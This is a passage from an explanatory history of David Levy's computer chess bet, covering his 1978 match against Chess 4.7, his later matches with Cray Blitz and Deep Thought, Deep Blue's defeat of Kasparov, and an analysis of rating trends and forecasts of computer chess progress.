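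Levy returned to quiet play in the fifth game and won the match.

### The ratings and the result

Chess 4.7 had a USCF rating of 2030 from 31 tournament games. Levy told the Computer History Museum that his own strength on that scale was perhaps 2510 at the time. For a gap of 480 points, the Elo formula predicts

1 / (1 + 10^(−480/400)) ≈ 0.94 of a point per game,

or about 4.7 points from five games. (Starting from his 1976 international rating of 2320 instead lowers this only to 4.6.) He scored 3.5, which is 70% of the points. Working backwards, the rating gap that would predict such a score is

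400 × log10(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 147 points.

Taken literally, this would put the program above 2350 on the American scale, more than 300 points higher than its rating.

Five games are far too few to support such a figure. If the program had won its three-pawn ending in the first game, Levy would have scored 3 out of 5, and the implied gap would have been 70 points. If he had won the fourth game, he would have scored 4.5, and the gap would have been 382. The calculation also assumes that both sides tried to win every game as reliably as they could, which Levy did not do in the fourth.

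In 2005, Newborn suggested that the program had been 150 to 200 points weaker than Levy. Levy thought the gap was larger, and said he could probably have won 3½–½ by avoiding risks in the fourth game. That score would imply a gap of about 340 points, which is plausible given how comfortably he won the later quiet games. But he also played quietly in the first game and nearly lost it. It's fair to excuse the fourth game as an experiment, but an estimate of the gap should also account for his luck in the first.

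The result still gives some reason to think that the program's rating of 2030 was too low. If the gap between them had really been 480 points, Levy would have scored 3½ or less in only about one in thirty such matches. The program was probably somewhat stronger than its rating, but still clearly weaker than Levy when he was careful.

### Paying the bet

Many people asked Levy whether everyone had paid. In a February 1979 letter to the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, he wrote that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly. Kozdrowicki had not, and had given no satisfactory answer to several letters and telephone calls. In 2005 Levy said that he had collected from only three of the four, so he received £1,000 of the £1,250.

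McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and none existed, but he was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. Still, a brute-force program had won one game against an International Master and nearly won another, which Levy's 1973 argument gave no reason to expect.

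Within weeks of the match, Levy wrote that it had been far more difficult than he "had dreamed possible" when he made the bet. In the 1980 sequel to his book, he maintained that he had been right in 1968, but added that his opponent in Toronto was very much stronger than he had thought, at the time of the bet, a program could become by 1978.

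## Later matches, program ratings and Levy's revised predictions

After Toronto, Levy bet on himself again, but for five years instead of ten. Dan McCracken, a computer scientist known for his FORTRAN textbooks, remarked that Levy surely wouldn't make another such bet now. Levy told the Computer History Museum that he replied he was good for another five years. They staked $1,000, probably early in 1979. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Levy refused to bet on ten years because of the progress he saw in the programs. In 1973 he had been sure that he would be safe until 1988.

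### Ten more years

The bet with McCracken ended in a match against Cray Blitz, which had won the world championship for programs in October 1983. Robert Hyatt and Albert Gower of the University of Southern Mississippi wrote the program, and Harry Nelson of Livermore made it faster. Levy won the match 4–0 in April 1984, alongside a computer chess conference in London. He had retired from competitive chess in 1978, so he trained for the match with Danny Kopec, another International Master, and they developed his Toronto strategy of doing nothing carefully further.

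The program also had practical problems during the match. Gower sat at the board and sent each move by terminal to Hyatt in another room. Hyatt telephoned it to Nelson, who entered it on a Cray computer in Minnesota. This process used up about a minute of the program's time per move and caused several errors, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4*, and the program lost the second and third games because of hardware failures. Hyatt still thought it would have lost the match without them, and the ratings support his view. Cray Blitz's main rival, Belle, had reached a US rating of 2203 in September 1983, about 300 points below Levy's in 1978. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that much higher is expected to score about 3.4 points in four games.

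Levy made no more bets, because he could see that programs were catching up. He still wanted programmers to have a target, so he offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. The offer was to last as long as he lived. He remembered no serious takers until a group at Carnegie Mellon University, including Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, built a machine called Deep Thought. Michie, who had doubled his stake against Levy in 1974, arranged the match.

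Levy lost all four games he played against Deep Thought in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. None lasted beyond move 42, and he resigned the third on move 22. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* reproduces a report in which Peter Jansen, who operated the program, wrote that bookmakers' odds had strongly favoured Levy. Levy, however, had predicted that he would lose 0–4.

His forecast for the ten extra years came true, since no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1988. But he had not met a top program since April 1984, so the forecast went largely untested for the last four years. In May 1988 an early version of Deep Thought played at about 2570 on the US scale in a tournament for masters. That was slightly above Levy's level ten years earlier, and he had played no serious chess since, so he might well have lost a match that summer if he had played one.

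Lack of practice explains some of the defeat in London. Regan estimates ratings solely from the quality of the moves, which he compares with the choices of a strong modern program. He puts Levy at 2280 in Toronto and 1820 in London, against 2885 for Deep Thought. The margins of error run from 325 to 560 points, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but Levy's own assessment agreed with the general pattern. He said that he was rusty and that the program was stronger than he had been at his best.

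### An International Master in all but name

Levy's forecast that no program would gain the IM title before 2000 was literally correct, because programs could not hold FIDE titles, as Matthew Phelps pointed out in the internet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). As a forecast about playing strength, it failed around 1988.

The first candidate was Hitech, which Berliner's group built at Carnegie Mellon. In 1988 it became the first program with a US rating above 2400. That July it won the Pennsylvania championship, beating the International Master Edward Formanek, and in September it beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker 3½–½. The Denker match is weaker evidence of Hitech's strength than it seems, because Denker was 74, largely retired and had an international rating of only 2300. By Levy's conversion, Hitech's 2400 was worth about 2250 internationally,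 still below his own level.

Deep Thought's results leave less room for doubt. In November 1988 it shared first place in a strong tournament in California, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal, and beat Bent Larsen, once a candidate for the world title. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against International Masters, according to the web page *Gary K.Kasparov*. Its US rating was 2552, or about 2400 on the international scale, which is the rating FIDE requires for the International Master title, according to Regan. Levy had expected programs to take more than twenty-six years to reach this level, but they took about fifteen.

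### Deep Blue and the world champion

The world champion, Garry Kasparov, was still much too strong for Deep Thought. In October 1989 he beat it in both games of what *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes as a fast-play match. IBM then hired members of the Deep Thought team, and their next machine was Deep Blue. Levy helped arrange its first match with Kasparov by negotiating with Kasparov's agent, drafting the contract and taking it to Hong Kong for IBM to sign. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2.

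In New York in May 1997, Deep Blue won the return match 3½–2½, beating the reigning world champion over six games at normal tournament speed. This was less than twenty-four years after Levy had dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. The world title was not at stake, so there was still no official electronic world champion.

The match was very close. The score corresponds to a gap of only 58 Elo points, and it depended on two odd games. In game two, Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn, which would have made the final score 3–3 with the other results unchanged. In game six, he played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order and lost quickly. Levy thought Kasparov was still slightly the better player. Soon after the match, in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) ranked Deep Blue among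 the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Even this more cautious assessment puts the program far above an International Master.

### The rate of progress

The table gives the main ratings on the US scale. Their quality varies, and the first three reflect a lack of knowledge more than the programs' strength.

| Year | Program | US rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
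| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1243 to 1640 | A few tournament games |
| About 1970 | Program on the CDC 6600 | 1750 | Levy's estimate, scale uncertain |
| 1974 | Chess 4.0 and Kaissa | Just above 1600 | Levy's estimate ten years later |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2030 | 31 tournament games |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | Official rating |
| 1988 | Hitech | Above 2400 | Official rating |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | Official rating |

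From 1750 in about 1970 to 2030 in 1978 is a gain of 35 points a year. Levy's international rating of 2380 in 1971 corresponds to about 2530 on this scale, and at 35 points a year a program would reach it around 1992. For no program to get there before 2000, progress had to average less than 26 points a year from 1970. (Without the conversion, taking 2380 as the target, the date is 1988 and the limit is 21 points a year.)

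Levy could not have made this calculation for his book, because the 1978 figure did not yet exist. The starting rating of 1750 is also doubtful. If he meant it as an international rating, it converts to 1900, and the gain to 1978 falls to 16 points a year. At that pace, programs would not have reached his level until about 2009, though 1900 was almost certainly too high.

Program ratings were flat before 1975, and anyone who extended that trend would have agreed with Levy. The trend ended almost as soon as he had finished writing. Ratings rose from 1600 in 1974 to 2203 in 1983, or 67 points a year. At that rate they would reach 2530 in 1988, the year Deep Thought beat Larsen. Levy had published both the 1974 and 1983 ratings by 1984, so he could have seen from them that his forecast for 2000 was likely to fail.

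### What Levy predicted after 1978

Levy had dropped the most sweeping of his forecasts by 1979, less than six years after his remark about science fiction. When *Omni* asked whether a computer could become world champion, he said that ten years earlier he would have called it nonsense. He was now "absolutely sure" that one would in due course be a "terrifyingly good world champion", according to the interview on Afflictor.

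He gave no year, but his reason was that within a decade computers might be a hundred thousand or a million times faster, and many of them could work on a game together. He said he would rather see a program win by examining a few lines intelligently. His guess about hardware was close to the speed that programmers eventually needed, but it was too optimistic, since reaching that speed took two decades and chips designed for chess. In 1976 Chess 4.5 examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second on a large computer. The Deep Blue of 1997 could analyse 200 million, according to the University of Alberta (1997), which is over 130,000 times as many.

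In 1984 a panel of experts at the ACM conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Levy wrote in November of that year that it could only be a matter of time before programs competed with world champions. He also predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994, and Deep Thought did so in 1988. He made a bolder forecast, reported in an article from about that time on World of Spectrum, that a home computer would be able to beat Belle and Cray Blitz within five to eight years. In late 1989 a program from Mephisto, a maker of home chess computers, won a game against Deep Thought, which was stronger than both Belle and Cray Blitz.

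Two years later he based his forecast on ratings rather than judgement. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) plotted programs' performance ratings in events against people, year by year, and fitted a straight line. In 2005 he recalled that the line had reached the world champion's level in 1997, and was pleased that it had turned out "spot on". But in the 1993 internet discussion, Jay Whitley described the graph from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book and gave the year as 1994.

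Whitley's date is probably right. He wrote before the outcome was known, whereas Levy was recalling the graph nineteen years after he drew it and eight years after Deep Blue's victory. The rate of 67 points a year also supports Whitley's date. Kasparov's international rating in 1985 was 2715, or about 2865 on the US scale, and a line rising at that rate from Belle's 2203 would reach that level around 1993. The book may have used a different version of the graph from the article. In either case, the date given by the line was within three years of the event.

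Levy did not trust his own graph. At the 1989 world championship for programs in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Hyatt, who took part, understood this to mean a match. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the date on his graph.

| Made in | Forecaster | Predicted year | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
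| 1986 | Levy's fitted line | 1994 (1997 in his recollection) | 3 years early, or exact |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Median of the survey | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Mean of those who named a year | 2005 | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, revising his answer of 2000 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Seven months after the Edmonton championship, Levy lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, but he kept underestimating its successors. Before the 1996 match he said that Kasparov could win 6–0. Deep Blue won the first game, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer* reports that Levy compared its style to a former world champion's. After the match he rated it 150 to 200 points below Kasparov and did not believe that the IBM team could close the gap in fifteen months. In 2005 he explained that he had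 spent many years listening to "people predicting progress faster than it came". McCarthy and Papert had taught him to discount such claims, and he continued to do so after the claims had become reasonable.

Straight-line extrapolation can also mislead. In 1990 Hsu, Campbell and two colleagues published a graph that implied a computer rating of 3200 by 1992, about 400 points above Kasparov's. Asked about this in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, after Deep Blue's 1996 defeat, Campbell said that they had never predicted such a rating and had only shown what would happen if trends continued. Levy's forecast was more accurate, but it was one extrapolation among several, and he had some luck.

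### Speed and knowledge

Levy based his dates on the programs' lack of strategic ideas, but deeper search might make up for that lack. Ken Thompson tested the effect of search depth by making Belle play against itself at different depths. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points, although a later experiment with Joe Condon showed smaller gains beyond seven ply. At 200 points a ply, faster hardware alone would have brought a program to Levy's 1971 level around 1987, but deeper search may improve a program's results less against people than against a copy of itself.

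Two groups at Carnegie Mellon drew opposite conclusions in 1990. Berliner and his colleagues ran many more such experiments and decided that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, because it could not make up for missing knowledge. Hsu's group expected a program that searched 14 or 15 ply, and followed important lines much further, to reach a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue somewhere between the two projections.

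Hitech is the best evidence for Berliner's side. Its hardware did not change between September 1985 and July 1988, yet it rose from the top 2% of American players to the top 0.5%, which Berliner credited to better use of the same resources. Even Deep Thought depended on more than speed. Jansen told Levy that the team had added thirty new terms to its evaluation function before their match. Levy still believed in knowledge. In 1990 he contributed a chapter on how programs would beat Kasparov to a book edited by Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer. Their introduction, in University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History* (1990), describes his proposal as a form of knowledge engineering, simple to state but hard to carry out.

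But these additions improved familiar methods and were not the conceptual progress that Levy had found lacking in 1973. Thompson wrote in the preface to the same book that Deep Thought, Hitech and Cray Blitz were "intensive applications of technology and known techniques". Levy had been right that the field was short of new ideas, but programs reached master and then grandmaster strength without them.

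The argument lasted longer when applied to the very best players. In 1993 Hyatt moved his forecast to a later date because of the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it to protect it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough to find out. He thought that general rules would take programs past masters and perhaps International Masters, but not past Kasparov. In April 1997 the chess column of The Spectator (1997) still called computers deficient in long-range strategic planning and predicted that Kasparov would win 4–2.

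Deep Blue's second game, about two weeks later, was the kind of chess these writers had in mind. It was a slow Ruy Lopez, an opening in which the players manoeuvre for a long time, and Kasparov's position grew steadily worse. Levy said that the program played "like an absolute strategic genius", in a type of position that programs could never handle when he was playing them. Kasparov found its play so hard to believe that he suspected grandmasters of helping it. Levy thought it played so well because the IBM team had given it a huge amount of knowledge about that opening. He had advised programmers in 1971 to work with strong players, and he knew grandmasters who had visited IBM to do so.

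This was one game in an opening the team had prepared, and in 2005 Levy doubted that any program had played another like it. It is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue had a general grasp of strategy, but it does show that a very deep search, guided by what masters had told the programmers, could produce moves that a world champion took for human planning. The match can't show how much speed and chess knowledge each contributed, because the team had increased both since 1996.

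After 1997 better methods became more important. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Based on move quality, Regan estimates ratings of 2905 for Pocket Fritz 4 on the phone and 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997, a difference within the margins of error. He also cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

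Much of this improvement came from searching more selectively. Later programs search less promising moves to a smaller depth, and stop early on lines where one side would still be well ahead after skipping a turn. Regan reports that with such methods an extra ply can multiply the work by less than two, compared with about six for alpha-beta alone. Levy had hoped in 1979 for a champion that examined fewer positions and chose them better. The later programs fulfilled this hope only in that they were more selective, and they still examined vastly more positions than any person.

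By 2017 the best programs had ratings of about 3230, while the highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the two scales match only roughly. Under the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in eight games against one of these programs. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in November 2005 is the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.
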